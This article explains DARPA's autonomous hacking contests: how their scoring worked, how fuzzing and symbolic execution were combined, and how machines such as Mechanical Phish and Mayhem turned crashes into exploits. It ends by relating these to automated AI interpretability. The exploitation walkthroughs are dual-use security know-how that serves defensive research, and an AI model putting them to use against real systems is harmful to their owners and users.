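# Targeted and exhaustive analysis in DARPA's autonomous hacking competitions, and the parallel with AI interpretability

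## Two ways to analyse a program: looking for a bug and accounting for everything

Automated program analysis uses software to examine other software, usually to find flaws that an attacker could exploit. People normally run the tools, read the output and decide what to do next. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has held two competitions, in 2016 and 2025, in which teams entered machines that had to find, demonstrate and repair flaws in unfamiliar programs without human help. Such a machine is called a cyber reasoning system (CRS).

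Neural networks, the systems behind current AI models, are like computer programs in that people can inspect every detail of the computation and still not understand it. Researchers are trying to automate the work of understanding these networks, and the contests are relevant because they showed what fully automated program analysis could achieve. What they suggest about neural networks depends largely on what "analysis" means. Finding a flaw in a program is a far smaller job than accounting for everything the program does, and a machine can be very good at the smaller job while making no progress on the larger one.

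### The two competitions

The final of the Cyber Grand Challenge took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven machines attacked and defended programs for a little over nine hours, based on the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an online record of the event. Challenge authors had written the programs for the contest and hidden bugs in them. The machines received the programs only as binaries, the compiled form that a computer runs. The programs ran on DECREE, a minimal operating system that DARPA also created for the contest. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won first place and $2 million (DARPA, 2016). Xandra, from the team TECHx, came second, and Mechanical Phish, from the Santa Barbara team Shellphish, came third.

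The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 until its final in August 2025. This time the machines worked on source code, the text that programmers write, in C and Java. In *SoK*, a study of the whole competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report that seven of 42 entrants reached the final, where their machines ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges drawn from real open-source projects. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for large language models, the AI behind chatbots, which the 2016 teams did not have. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) named Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, as the winner. The New York company Trail of Bits came second and Theori, a US and South Korean team, third. Shellphish was again a finalist.

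So only the 2016 contest tested binary analysis. The two contests also used different kinds of programs. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's report on its own machine, contrasts the "simplified binaries" of 2016 with the working software that the later contest aimed to protect, some of it in healthcare and energy systems.

### Programs, binaries and bugs

A program is a list of instructions. Programmers write it as source code, in a language that people can read. For example, a line might set "total" to "price" times "quantity". For a language such as C, a program called a compiler then translates the source code into numeric instructions for the processor, called the binary. The binary does the same multiplication, but a reader sees only that the processor fetches two numbers from memory, multiplies them and stores the result in a third place. Brooks (2017), in *Survey of Automated Vulnerability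 Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques*, points out that analysts of binaries lack the source code's data types and data structures, which make it easier to reason about how an input moves through the program. However, a binary contains details that the source code lacks, such as the layout of memory, and many flaws depend on these details. Analysts often have no choice, because the binary may be all they can get for malicious software or the built-in software of a device.

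A bug is a mistake that makes a program do something its author did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit. For example, a program might reserve memory for a 16-character name but never check the length of the name it receives. A 40-character name would then overwrite the neighbouring memory, which is called a buffer overflow. Usually the program crashes, but if that memory holds the address of the next instruction, an attacker can choose the extra characters to control which instructions the processor runs. In Brooks's figures, overflows were among the three most reported types of vulnerability in both 2015 and 2016.

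Both competitions asked for proofs of vulnerability (PoVs). A PoV is an input that demonstrates a flaw by triggering it, or a small program that supplies such an input. For the buffer overflow, the 40-character name would be enough. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account of the 2016 scoring by people who designed it, calls such an input the "most indisputable" way to prove that a vulnerability exists.

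### How a machine looks for a bug

Static analysis examines a program without running it. A tool might trace every route from where a name enters the program to where the program stores it, and print a warning if nothing along a route checks the name's length. Brooks explains that this is difficult because a binary often computes the destination of a jump while it runs, so a tool that only reads the binary has to approximate where execution can go. A bad approximation produces false alarms or hides real flaws. A more basic drawback for the contest was that static analysis reports only that there could be a bug. Team Shellphish (2017) write in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* that they set it aside because they needed an input that triggers one.

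At the other extreme, a fuzzer runs the program on very many generated inputs and monitors its behaviour. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word to 1990, when Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. Many later fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, then keep and modify the inputs that reach new parts. Neither method requires information about what the program is for, so a fuzzer can crash a chess program without being given a description of it.

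A fuzzer gets stuck at checks that very few inputs pass. If the program continues only when the input contains one particular four-byte number, a random guess has one chance in 2<sup>32</sup>, about 4.3 billion, of passing. Symbolic execution handles such checks by treating the inputs as unknowns, collecting the conditions along a path through the program, and solving them like equations.

Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, work through a small case. A function takes two numbers, *a* and *b*. It starts with *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. If *a* is not zero, it sets *y* to *x* + 3, which is 4, and then, if *b* is zero, it sets *x* to 2(*a* + *b*). The function fails if *x* and *y* end up equal. There are three paths through it:

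- When *a* is zero, *x* stays at 1 and *y* at 0, so the function cannot fail.
- When neither *a* nor *b* is zero, *x* is 1 and *y* is 4, so again it cannot fail.
- When *a* is not zero and *b* is, *y* is 4 and *x* is 2(*a* + *b*), so the function fails if 2(*a* + *b*) − 4 = 0.

A program called a constraint solver takes the conditions of the last path and returns *a* = 2, *b* = 0. Random guessing would be very unlikely to find that pair. The three lines above also cover every other pair of numbers that anyone could enter, which no amount of fuzzing would have done. However, the engine must follow every path, and large programs have far too many. Team Shellphish found that fuzzing worked well on large programs but poorly on difficult checks, and that symbolic execution did the reverse, so their machine combined the two.

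Every technique needs a test oracle, which is whatever decides that a run went wrong. A crash is the easiest oracle to use, because the operating system reports it without anyone having to specify what the program should have done. Programmers can also add a detector that stops the program as soon as it touches memory outside its bounds, which catches overflows that don't cause a crash. But if a calculator multiplies 6 by 7 and prints 41, there is no crash or memory error, and only a person or program that already has the right answer can detect the failure. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the problem as telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input, and observe that a human has to judge wherever the oracle hasn't been automated. A machine that works alone can therefore search only for the kinds of failure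 that its oracle detects.

### Targeted analysis and three meanings of "exhaustive"

Targeted analysis tries to answer one question about a system, such as whether some input makes it crash. It can ignore everything irrelevant to that question. An analyst checking whether a long name overflows the memory reserved for it does not need to know how the same program calculates tax.

Exhaustive analysis leaves nothing out. People use the word "exhaustive" for at least three different achievements, depending on what they think the analysis has to cover.

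Accounting for everything can mean describing every part. For a binary with 2,000 functions (named blocks of instructions that each do one job), this could be one sentence per function saying what it does. These sentences would help a reader a great deal, but they would not show that the program is safe, even if all 2,000 were true. One function might be accurately described as reading a name of up to 64 characters, and another as copying that name into a space of 16. The overflow results from the combination of the two functions, which none of the sentences describes.

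Accounting for everything can also mean proving that one stated property holds on every execution, for instance that no input makes the program write outside its memory. Such a proof addresses the same narrow question as a targeted analysis, but it covers every possible run. Proofs of this kind exist for real software. They establish only the stated property, so a calculator that never writes outside its memory may still print wrong answers.

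In the most demanding sense, accounting for everything means establishing, for every input, what the program does and whether it should do that. For a few components, one line can fully specify the correct behaviour. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) discusses a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers, whose specification is that the output equals the product. Most programs have no complete specification. For example, nobody has written down everything a web browser should do on every possible page, so anyone accounting for all its behaviour would first have to decide what counts as correct.

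An analysis can succeed in one of these senses without succeeding in another. The proof about *a* and *b* covers every execution for one property, and it doesn't depend on a description of what the function is for. A table listing the output for every input would cover all behaviour without describing any part. Complete knowledge of behaviour would settle any single property of that behaviour, at least in principle, but descriptions of the parts would not, as the two functions that share the name show.

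### Why one bug is cheap and all paths are not

A yes/no decision in a program is a branch, and each independent branch doubles the number of paths through the program. A program with 40 independent branches has 2<sup>40</sup> paths, about 1.1 trillion. Even a simple loop can produce that many if it examines 40 characters and does one thing for a letter and another for anything else. Trying each path once would take about three and a half years at 10,000 runs a second, whereas a single run on one input can show that the program has a bug.

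A thousand machines would get through the 40 branches in a little over a day, but ten more branches would bring the time back up to three and a half years. Even after running every path, the work would not be complete, because many different inputs can follow the same path and perhaps only one of them fails, as when a program divides by a number that is zero in a single case. Symbolic execution avoids this problem by handling all the inputs on a path at once, but it still has to go through the paths. Baldoni and colleagues judge that exhaustive symbolic execution is unlikely to scale beyond small applications, and the later survey *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) finds that current techniques ease the growth in paths without removing it.

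Dijkstra made the same calculation for the multiplier. It has 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs of inputs, and at some tens of microseconds for each multiplication, a full test would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that nobody can establish correctness while treating the mechanism as a black box, and that one has to use its internal structure. If an analyst can prove that the 40 branches do not affect one another, and that a failure could only arise inside one of them, then it is enough to check the two outcomes of each branch separately, which takes 80 checks instead of a trillion. Exhaustive analysis therefore does not always have to try paths one by one, though the proof is hard because branches in real programs very often do affect one another.

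Dijkstra also gave the best-known statement of the asymmetry between finding bugs and ruling them out: testing can show that bugs are present, but never that they are absent. A PoV proves that a bug exists because anyone can run the program on the input and watch it fail, whether the input came from an expert, a random generator or a language model. A failed search doesn't prove that the program has no bugs. The search may have missed the path that contains the bug, or reached it only with values that didn't trigger the bug, or the program may have failed in a way that the oracle doesn't detect. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that testing can rule out bugs when there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. For example, if a function takes a single byte and always gives the same output for the same byte, correct answers on all 256 possible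 inputs prove it correct.

A PoV shows only that a program fails on a particular input. It does not show why the program fails, whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere, or what the rest of the program does. A machine could produce a thousand valid PoVs without anyone being able to describe a single function in the program.

There is also a limit in principle. Rice's theorem implies that if the answer to a question about behaviour is yes for some programs and no for others, no general procedure can decide it for all programs. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of the theorem for program analysis in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*. The theorem still allows answers for particular programs, such as the one just given for the function with *a* and *b*.

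### The corresponding aims in interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal computations do. A large network contains billions of numbers that were set by training rather than chosen by a programmer. Researchers can read every number, as an analyst can read every instruction in a binary, and still not know what any of them contributes. Researchers trying to automate this work have two aims. Some want an exhaustive description, meaning one that covers every part of the network, though it would not by itself show that any property holds on every input. Others want to answer one question at a time, such as whether a model has a hidden behaviour that its developers did not intend, and can leave most of the network undescribed.

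## The 2016 contest's rules, and defence without diagnosis

Price and colleagues write that the Cyber Grand Challenge would not have been needed if a technique could produce "a complete listing of embedded exploitable vulnerabilities" for a program. No such technique existed, so the designers could not measure a program's security in absolute terms. Instead, they measured it relative to the attacks that people or machines had come up with, by checking whether those attacks succeeded.

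The scoring also had to be automatic, since the machines would submit far more programs than experts could judge. The designers did not want to favour any method either, so a team could earn points for protecting a program without showing that its machine had understood or even found the flaw. Several teams took advantage of this.

### How a machine earned points

For each binary it received, a machine could submit a replacement, meaning an altered version that was supposed to resist attack, and a PoV. In both the 2015 qualifier and the 2016 final, the score for a program was:

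score = availability × security × evaluation

The designers multiplied the three factors so that no team could win by excelling at only one of them.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and measured whether the replacement still worked. Without this factor, a team could have achieved perfect security with a program that did nothing. Availability was the lower of two scores, one for passing tests and one for performance. The performance score depended on the largest of the extra memory, the extra processor time, and a quarter of the extra file size. In the qualifier, the first 10% of overhead carried no penalty, and a replacement with 100% overhead scored zero. The final allowed only 5% without penalty and also counted elapsed time, because teams could now filter network traffic.

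The other two factors changed more between the events:

| Factor | Qualifier, 2015 | Final, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 0 if the replacement stopped none of the challenge author's PoVs, otherwise 1 + (R + C)/2 | 1 if any rival's PoV succeeded in that round, otherwise 2 |
| Evaluation | 2 for a working PoV against the original program, otherwise 1 | 1 + n/6, where n is how many of the six rivals the machine exploited |

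Here R is a score for withstanding the author's PoVs, and C is 1 if the replacement withstood every PoV from the other entrants and 0 otherwise. The designers gave the author's PoVs priority because the qualifier was online and open to anyone, so a team could have registered fake entrants to submit attacks it already knew how to stop.

In the qualifier, a machine that solved a program perfectly scored 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. One that found a PoV but returned the original program scored 1 × 0 × 2 = 0, and one that did nothing scored 1 × 0 × 1 = 0.

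The final had 96 rounds. The organisers multiplied each score by 100 and added up the results over all programs and rounds. In each round, a machine that did nothing scored 1 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 200 for each program that no rival exploited, and 100 for each one that a rival did exploit. A machine that exploited two of its six rivals through a program, and that no rival exploited through the same program, scored 1 × 2 × 1.33 × 100, or about 267.

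Doing nothing could now earn a team points because the final no longer used the authors' PoVs, so only rivals could show that a program was insecure. The designers expected teams to keep changing their binaries in response to attacks, which would probably have stopped the authors' PoVs from working after the first round.

Replacing a binary also took the program out of service for one round, during which it scored zero and rivals could download and inspect the new version. A team lost 200 points by making even a flawless replacement when nobody was attacking the program, but only 100 points a round to a successful attack. A precautionary replacement therefore raised a team's score only if it prevented more than two rounds of successful attacks.

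PoVs were harder to produce in the final than in the qualifier, where any input that crashed the program was enough. The final accepted only two kinds. One crashed the program while setting two of the processor's registers, including the one that holds the address of the next instruction, to values agreed in advance, which showed that an attacker could take control. The other extracted four bytes from a secret page of memory, which stood in for stealing data.

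### Tests in place of a specification

To score functionality, the organisers needed to know what each program was supposed to do. Each challenge author therefore supplied a generator that could produce thousands of test cases, each containing an input and the logic for checking the program's response. Price and colleagues call this an "automatically checkable specification". According to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, an account from one of the two organisations behind Xandra, the generators could produce millions of sample interactions, and DARPA used them to detect replacements that no longer worked.

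People had therefore supplied the tests for correct behaviour before the machines started. These tests covered only a sample of that behaviour, so a replacement could lose an untested feature without its score changing.

### An operating system with seven system calls

Programs use system calls to have the operating system send data, provide memory and so on. A symbolic execution engine does not run the program normally, so its builders have to write a model of what each system call does. Linux has more than 300 system calls, while DECREE had only seven. These ended the program, sent data, received data, waited for data, obtained memory, released memory and supplied random numbers, so a program could not store a file.

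Team Shellphish report that many of their members thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the time. A member of Mayhem's team told Vamosi, in the podcast episode *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, that the organisers seemed to want to compare search algorithms rather than how well each team had dealt with the quirks of Linux. That is a sensible way to run a contest, but it limits what we can conclude from the results about ordinary software. In *Mechanical Phish*, a later article on Shellphish's machine, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) compare the contest to DARPA's first race for self-driving cars, which took place in a desert. They expected the 2016 machines to do as badly on real software as those cars would have done in a city.

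### The qualifier: more programs protected than crashed

The qualifier began on 3 June 2015 and gave the machines 24 hours to work on 131 programs. Shellphish had built its entry in about two and a half weeks. The entry crashed 42 programs and prevented crashes in 49, so it must have protected at least seven in which it had not found a crash.

It could do this because it had two kinds of patch, which Shoshitaishvili and colleagues call "targeted", for when the machine had found a specific vulnerability, and "general", for when it had not. The general patches came from a tool named Fidget, which changed where a program kept its variables in memory. Fidget inserted unused bytes between them, sometimes thousands, so that the excess characters of an overflow would land where they did no harm. It could make this change without first finding an overflow. However, it often could not determine whether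 two memory accesses involved the same variable, and if it moved only one of them, the program broke.

The targeted patches did not require much more understanding. Shellphish's tool reran the program on a PoV, found which instruction crashed, and inserted a check before it that made the program exit cleanly if the instruction was about to use invalid memory. The tool repeated this until no PoV caused a crash. If a program copied a 40-character name into a 16-character space, such a patch could stop the crash without adding the missing length check. Team Shellphish also found that at least one other qualifying team had used a cruder version, which replaced the crashing instruction with a command to exit. This earned points too, because exiting did not count as a crash.

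Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) describes an even wider gap between finding vulnerabilities and protecting programs. The company's machine identified vulnerabilities in 65 programs and successfully patched 94, so it protected at least 29 in which it had found none. Its engineers had tried patches based on specific bugs, which ran slightly faster, but chose generic ones because these also fixed bugs the machine couldn't find.

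Their generic method started by assuming that every memory access in the program needed a check, then removed the checks from accesses that were provably safe. If a remaining check failed, the program stopped before making the invalid access. Like exhaustive analysis, this covers every execution for one stated property, but it enforces the property while the program runs instead of proving beforehand that the program never makes an invalid access. The checks work just as well against an attacker's input that nobody has thought of.

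The drawback was speed. The official measurements put the median increase in processor time at 76%, whereas the company's own tests had shown 33% for its slowest method. Of the 94 patched programs, 56 kept all their functions, 30 kept some and 8 did not work. The machine would have scored 106 and come second by its own estimate, but it scored 21.36 and came ninth. Only seven teams went through to the final.

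### Hardening a program without knowing its flaw

Mechanical Phish, Shellphish's machine for the final, used only generic defences. The team had also planned targeted patches, but was short of people and worried about replacing the same binary too often. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that the patching component hardened binaries without directly using any knowledge of how an attacker could exploit them.

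One of Mechanical Phish's techniques protected return addresses, which tell a program where to continue after a function ends and which an overflow can overwrite. Mechanical Phish inserted code that scrambled every saved return address with a random number, picked when the program started, and unscrambled the address just before use. An attacker's address was never scrambled, so unscrambling turns it into an unpredictable number and the program will probably crash. The overflow still happens, but the attacker no longer controls what follows, and in the final an uncontrolled crash did not count as a PoV.

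Another technique targeted the scoring rules. A rival could score by extracting four consecutive bytes from the secret page, so Mechanical Phish added code that prevented any four consecutive bytes of the page from being sent. This blocked the proof regardless of which flaw had exposed the page.

Adding code to a binary is difficult because everything after the insertion moves, and every address that refers to it has to change. A binary doesn't label its addresses. The number 134,512,640 might be the location of a function, which a patching tool must update, or a quantity the program uses in a calculation, which it must leave alone. Shellphish's main tool split the whole binary into individual instructions, worked out which numbers were probably addresses, inserted the new code and reassembled the program. When that failed, a second tool left the original code in place and inserted jumps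 to the additions, which was slower but slightly more reliable.

Reassembly worked on almost all the contest's binaries. They were mostly small and self-contained, and were rarely compiled with optimisations, which make a program faster but harder to take apart. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues do not expect good results on large programs, and say they cannot guarantee that their method never mistakes an ordinary number for an address.

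A tool of this kind processes every instruction in a program, but its output is another binary, which doesn't show what any function is for. The tool has to distinguish code from data and addresses from other numbers, and it can do that for a chess program or a mail server without any information about chess or mail. Processing every part of a program is therefore not enough for an exhaustive description, which also has to include information about each part.

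When hardening programs, Mechanical Phish saved time by leaving return addresses unprotected in any function that more than five others called, on the assumption that such functions rarely contain bugs.

The designers had hoped teams would repair specific flaws, and penalised memory and processor use partly to discourage general hardening. This did not work, because the contest programs were so small that almost any addition looked like a large increase in resource use. To compensate, the organisers had padded each binary with a PDF document and code that read through it. Teams discovered that they could remove most of this padding and use the savings to offset the overhead of generic defences. Price and colleagues conclude that limits on availability cannot by themselves force teams to make specific repairs to small programs.

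### What Xandra and Mayhem did differently

Xandra and Mayhem combined generic hardening with patches for particular bugs. *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, a set of slides by Davidson, a member of Xandra's team, describes a check that Xandra added to returns and other jumps whose destination the program works out as it runs. Before such a jump, the check looked for a marker at the destination and stopped the program if there was none. Xandra used formal methods to prove that some of these jumps were safe, and left those unchecked to save time. It also patched the places where it had confirmed a crash. Rivals got past Xandra's defences on only one program, in one round.

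*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) explains that Mayhem's hardening was also "agnostic" about whether a program had a vulnerability. Brumley is the chief executive of ForAllSecure, which built Mayhem. When Mayhem found a bug, it also rewrote that portion of the code to add safety checks. It generated its own tests as soon as it received a binary, and replayed them on several candidate patches to see which preserved the program's functions and speed.

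*Automatically Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Binary Programs via Partially Recompilable Decompilation* (2022) describes a way to turn part of a binary back into source code so that existing repair tools can work on it. Two such tools together dealt with 85 of 148 defects, including 20 that the winning machine had failed to patch. They also produced code that people could read and amend, unlike a binary-only patch.

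The machines also differed in how often they used their defences. Mechanical Phish replaced almost every program once, whether or not anyone was attacking it. Mayhem replaced only ten. Alex Rebert, who led ForAllSecure's team, told Vamosi that they looked for signs that an attack was likely. For example, if Mayhem found a bug within seconds of receiving a program, other machines would probably find it too. Brumley explains that if a patch slowed the program by more than 5%, it could be better to keep the original with its bug.

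Davidson ranks the seven finalists on each factor and estimates how many points each gained or lost by defending. These are the figures for the top three, with the final scores that Team Shellphish list:

| Machine | Security | Evaluation | Availability | Effect of defending | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 6th | 6th | 1st | +8,372 | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 1st | 4th | 2nd | +1,630 | 262,036 |
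| Mechanical Phish | 2nd | 1st | 5th | −12,146 | 254,452 |

The other four finalists also lost points by defending. Mechanical Phish gained 13,162 points by defending programs that somebody exploited, but lost 25,308 by defending programs that nobody exploited.

### Why doing nothing would have come third

Shellphish based its strategy on a wrong forecast that rivals would exploit about 70% of the programs, roughly the share that machines had crashed in the qualifier. Patching everything would have made sense at that rate, but the finalists exploited only 20 of the 82 programs. Mechanical Phish lost about 17,000 points just from the rounds in which its programs were out of service.

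It lost more through failed patches. The machine produced replacements for 78 programs, then withdrew ten because they no longer worked and seven because they were too slow. In earlier trials, fewer than 2% had failed in either way.

After the contest, Shellphish calculated what its machine would have scored with other strategies:

| Strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a program only after finding an exploit for it | 271,506 | 1st |
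| Never patch, but keep attacking | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | 3rd |
| Patch everything (the actual result) | 254,452 | 3rd |

For the two strategies without patches, the team assumed that once an exploit had worked against anyone, it would hit Mechanical Phish in that round and every later one. Even so, these strategies did better than patching everything. Most programs were never successfully attacked, so leaving them alone earned 200 points a round with no downtime and no risk of a faulty patch. Patching only after finding an exploit did better still. Rivals might also find an exploit that Mechanical Phish had found, so the machine would have accepted the downtime and risk of patching mainly for programs that were likely to need protection.

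Mechanical Phish would have scored 11,387 more points by attacking without ever patching than by doing nothing. It exploited more programs than any other machine, yet its attacks would have added less than 5% to an idle machine's score.

These calculations assume the other teams would have behaved the same way. Team Shellphish acknowledge that rivals may have held back exploits because everyone had already patched against them, though they doubt this happened often. The small differences are also unreliable because the measurements were noisy. On first-round programs, which nobody had yet been able to change, average availability ranged from 0.9985 for the luckiest team to 0.9824 for Shellphish. The team estimate that swapping these two figures would have shifted a total score by 3.2%. The simulated win was by only 1,464 points, or about 0.5%, and doing nothing beat the actual result by even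 less. The loss from patching everything is better established, since Davidson's figure of 12,146 points is close to the 12,613 that Shellphish's calculation gives.

Mayhem came close to testing the idle strategy. Partway through the final, its team noticed that it had stopped sending network traffic, although they had programmed it to send something every round. It was still drawing a lot of power, but the rules did not allow anyone to touch it. Rebert later told the audience that it had stopped submitting patches and PoVs. Its last successful attack came in round 49, and it was out of action for most of the second half. But the programs it had already fielded kept running and earned 200 points a round whenever nobody exploited them. Rivals that were still working gained points by attacking but lost many of them by replacing binaries. Mayhem had built up a large lead before it failed, and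 won by 8,006 points.

A high total in the final was thus partly a reward for leaving programs alone, and it is even less informative about how secure those programs were. All 82 programs contained at least one flaw that the author had planted and could demonstrate. Yet for the 62 that no machine exploited, every team received full marks for security in every round in which the program was running. The scoring treated a program without flaws the same as one whose flaws all seven machines had failed to exploit. The qualifier was stricter, because a replacement had to stop at least one of the author's PoVs to score, but it too tested only for flaws somebody already knew about.

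## How the 2016 machines found and exploited bugs

Mechanical Phish exploited more programs than any other finalist, and Shellphish later published its code and detailed accounts of how it worked. The system first searched for inputs that crashed a program. Separate tools then tried to turn each crash into a PoV that the organisers would accept.

### Fuzzing until it stalls, then solving for the next branch

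The search started with American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a publicly available fuzzer that every finalist used, according to Team Shellphish. AFL treats a program as a set of blocks, which are sequences of instructions with no branch inside. It runs the program on an input and records which block followed which and roughly how often, but almost nothing else about the program. If the input produces a pair of blocks that no earlier input produced, or repeats a loop many more times than earlier inputs did, AFL keeps the input and tries altered copies of it.

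Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Driller* where this method stalls. Their simplest example is a program that reads a 32-bit number and crashes only if it is 19,114,957. Random guessing needs about 4.3 billion tries on average, or five days at 10,000 tries a second. AFL's strategy of keeping inputs that reach new code doesn't help, because every wrong number takes the same path, however close it is to the right one. Symbolic execution gets the number from a constraint solver in a single query.

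Another of their examples is much harder for symbolic execution than for AFL. A program reads 100 characters and crashes if exactly 25 of them are the letter B. Each character either is a B or isn't, so a symbolic execution engine faces up to 2<sup>100</sup> paths, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. An input with more Bs takes one particular branch more often, so AFL can keep such inputs and add to them.

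Driller, the tool that Shellphish built, combines the two methods. Suppose a program demands 25 Bs and then one particular 32-bit number. The search goes like this:

1. AFL runs until it has made a preset number of changes without reaching anything new. By then it has an input with 25 Bs and a wrong number.
2. Driller runs the inputs that AFL kept through a symbolic execution engine, with every byte fixed at its actual value. Each branch now has only one possible outcome, so the engine follows one path per input instead of 2<sup>100</sup>.
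3. At each branch, Driller checks whether the other side would produce a pair of blocks that AFL has not seen. When it gets to the check on the number, it stops holding the bytes fixed, keeps the conditions that the program has imposed so far, and asks the solver for an input that passes.
4. Driller gives the new input to AFL, which starts altering it in turn.

The number of paths Driller has to trace therefore depends on the number of inputs AFL kept, which is usually small, and hardly at all on the number of paths in the program.

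Stephens and colleagues trace this process in a qualifier program that models electrical circuits. AFL stalled after 58 blocks, at a check for one of two 32-bit codes that select what the program should do. Driller solved for both codes, but AFL soon got stuck at another check. After Driller passed that one, AFL explored 271 more blocks before it stalled again. The third round of solving opened up 74 more, including the part that adds a circuit breaker to the design. That part led to a missing check, and AFL crashed the program after about two and a quarter hours. Neither fuzzing nor symbolic execution alone had found the crash. Driller neither used nor produced any information about circuits.

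The researchers also compared the methods on 126 programs from the qualifier, with up to 24 hours for each program. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16, AFL alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77. Driller matched the best entrant in the qualifier, although Stephens and colleagues point out that they had more time to refine their tool.

Most of Driller's crashes thus came from ordinary fuzzing. AFL stalled on 41 of the 58 programs it could not crash. Driller found new inputs for only 13 of those 41, and nine of the 13 then crashed. On the other 17 of the 58, AFL kept finding new paths until time ran out.

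### What Driller does not explore

Driller avoids path explosion by examining only the paths that AFL has already taken and short detours from them. It can therefore miss a bug that needs an unusual combination of branches, even if AFL has taken each branch separately.

Driller also inherits AFL's crude record of which branches inputs have already taken. Stephens and colleagues give the example of a program that recognises three commands by calling the same text-comparison function once for each. After an input has taken the branches inside that function, Driller counts them as seen, even when the function is comparing the input with a different command. It may then never solve for the command that leads to the crash. To reduce the problem, Driller explores a little way past each new branch, which the researchers call an imperfect solution.

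AFL becomes useless on some programs. Suppose a program accepts a command only with a matching hash, a number calculated from the command's characters. The solver can produce a command and its hash, but almost any random change to either one breaks the match, and the program rejects the input. Driller then has to rely on symbolic execution to find every new path, and if the code beyond the check has too many paths, it gets no further than symbolic execution alone.

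### From a crash to a PoV

In the final, a PoV that crashed a program earned nothing unless it also controlled what the processor did next or extracted secret data. Team Shellphish write that Mechanical Phish "does not need to understand the root cause of the bug" to produce such a PoV. It only needed to determine which registers and parts of memory the input controlled at the crash, and whether some input would set them to the required values.

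Shoshitaishvili and colleagues illustrate this with a short function that reads a name into a 20-byte space and prints a greeting. The function's return address is stored just after that space. AFL soon tries a name that is too long, and the extra characters overwrite the address. The program then crashes because the processor tries to continue at a meaningless location.

Mechanical Phish then reran the crashing input, treating its bytes as unknowns. At the crash, the address of the next instruction was equal to bytes 21 through 24 of the input. Nothing in the program restricted those four bytes, so the input could send the processor to any address. The machine added the intended outcome as a further condition, and the solver returned an input that satisfied all the conditions. In the published example, the first 20 bytes hold the attacker's instructions and the next four hold the address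 of those instructions.

A person would say that the function fails to check the length of the name, but that explanation appears nowhere in the process. The team listed four types of crash they expected and wrote several techniques for each, rather than trying to design a general method of exploitation. Very different mistakes can cause the same type of crash. A program may overwrite an address because it copied too much text, used memory it had already released, or looked up item 50 in a list of 20. Mechanical Phish could exploit all three in the same way, and its PoV would not show which mistake the programmer had made.

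Some flaws don't cause a crash. A program might read past the end of a piece of text and print whatever comes next, which could include secret data. Looking for crashes would miss these flaws, so the team built a separate tool that traced whether bytes from the contest's secret page reached the output. The tool was too slow to run on every input, so they ran it only on the inputs that AFL had kept, hoping these would include any that leaked data.

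Randomness also made the search harder. If a program behaves differently each time it runs, AFL cannot determine whether a new path resulted from a change to the input, so Team Shellphish made every "random" number the same during the search. But the PoV then had to work against a program with real random numbers. The team describe a program that prints a multiplication such as 6329 × 4291 and waits for the answer. To handle such cases, they included a constraint solver in every PoV to calculate the right reply during the attack.

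### Mayhem: report only what you can exploit

The first version of Mayhem came from Carnegie Mellon University in 2012. In *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues describe a system that reported a bug only if it could produce a working exploit for it. As Mayhem followed a path through a program, it built one formula for the conditions needed to stay on that path and another for the conditions that would let an attacker take control. If the solver found an input that satisfied both, that input was the exploit. Otherwise, Mayhem carried on without reporting a bug.

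This rule spared users false alarms, but it also kept Mayhem from reporting bugs that it reached and couldn't exploit. Cha and colleagues demonstrated 29 exploitable vulnerabilities in Linux and Windows programs, 27 of which were already known.

The early Mayhem relied on symbolic execution, and much of the paper is about reducing the time and memory this took. Some engines followed one path at a time and restarted the program for each new path, which could mean repeating millions of instructions. Others copied the program's state at every branch, which avoided the repetition but soon filled the memory. Mayhem made copies until memory ran short, then saved some of them as checkpoints to resume later. This let it explore paths faster but didn't reduce the number of them.

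Brumley writes that the team had been looking for the best single technique and realised during the contest that this was a mistake. By 2016 Mayhem ran fuzzing and symbolic execution side by side and passed results between them, much as Driller did. Fuzzing found 67% of its bugs and symbolic execution 33%, but Brumley warns that these figures count only the technique used in the last step. Symbolic execution often reached a promising part of the code first, and fuzzing then found the bug there.

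Brumley also reports that the university team ran Mayhem on every program in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Testing the 37,391 programs took three years of processor time, divided among many rented machines, and produced 2.6 million crashes, which came from 13,875 new bugs. For 250 of those bugs, just under 2%, Mayhem produced an exploit that gave an attacker a command prompt. Brumley puts the cost at 28 cents per new bug and $21 per exploit. These prices imply totals of about $3,900 and $5,250, so they can't both be based on the same total, but either way the survey cost only a few thousand dollars.

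For comparison, Brumley mentions an expert who won $145,000 at a 2016 contest with three exploits. Those exploits targeted fully updated web browsers, whose makers spend heavily on security, while the Debian survey included thousands of programs that had probably received little attention. The low price is for finding whichever bugs are easiest to find across a very large collection. We can't infer from it how much it would have cost to find a bug in a particular browser with Mayhem, or whether Mayhem could have found one at all.

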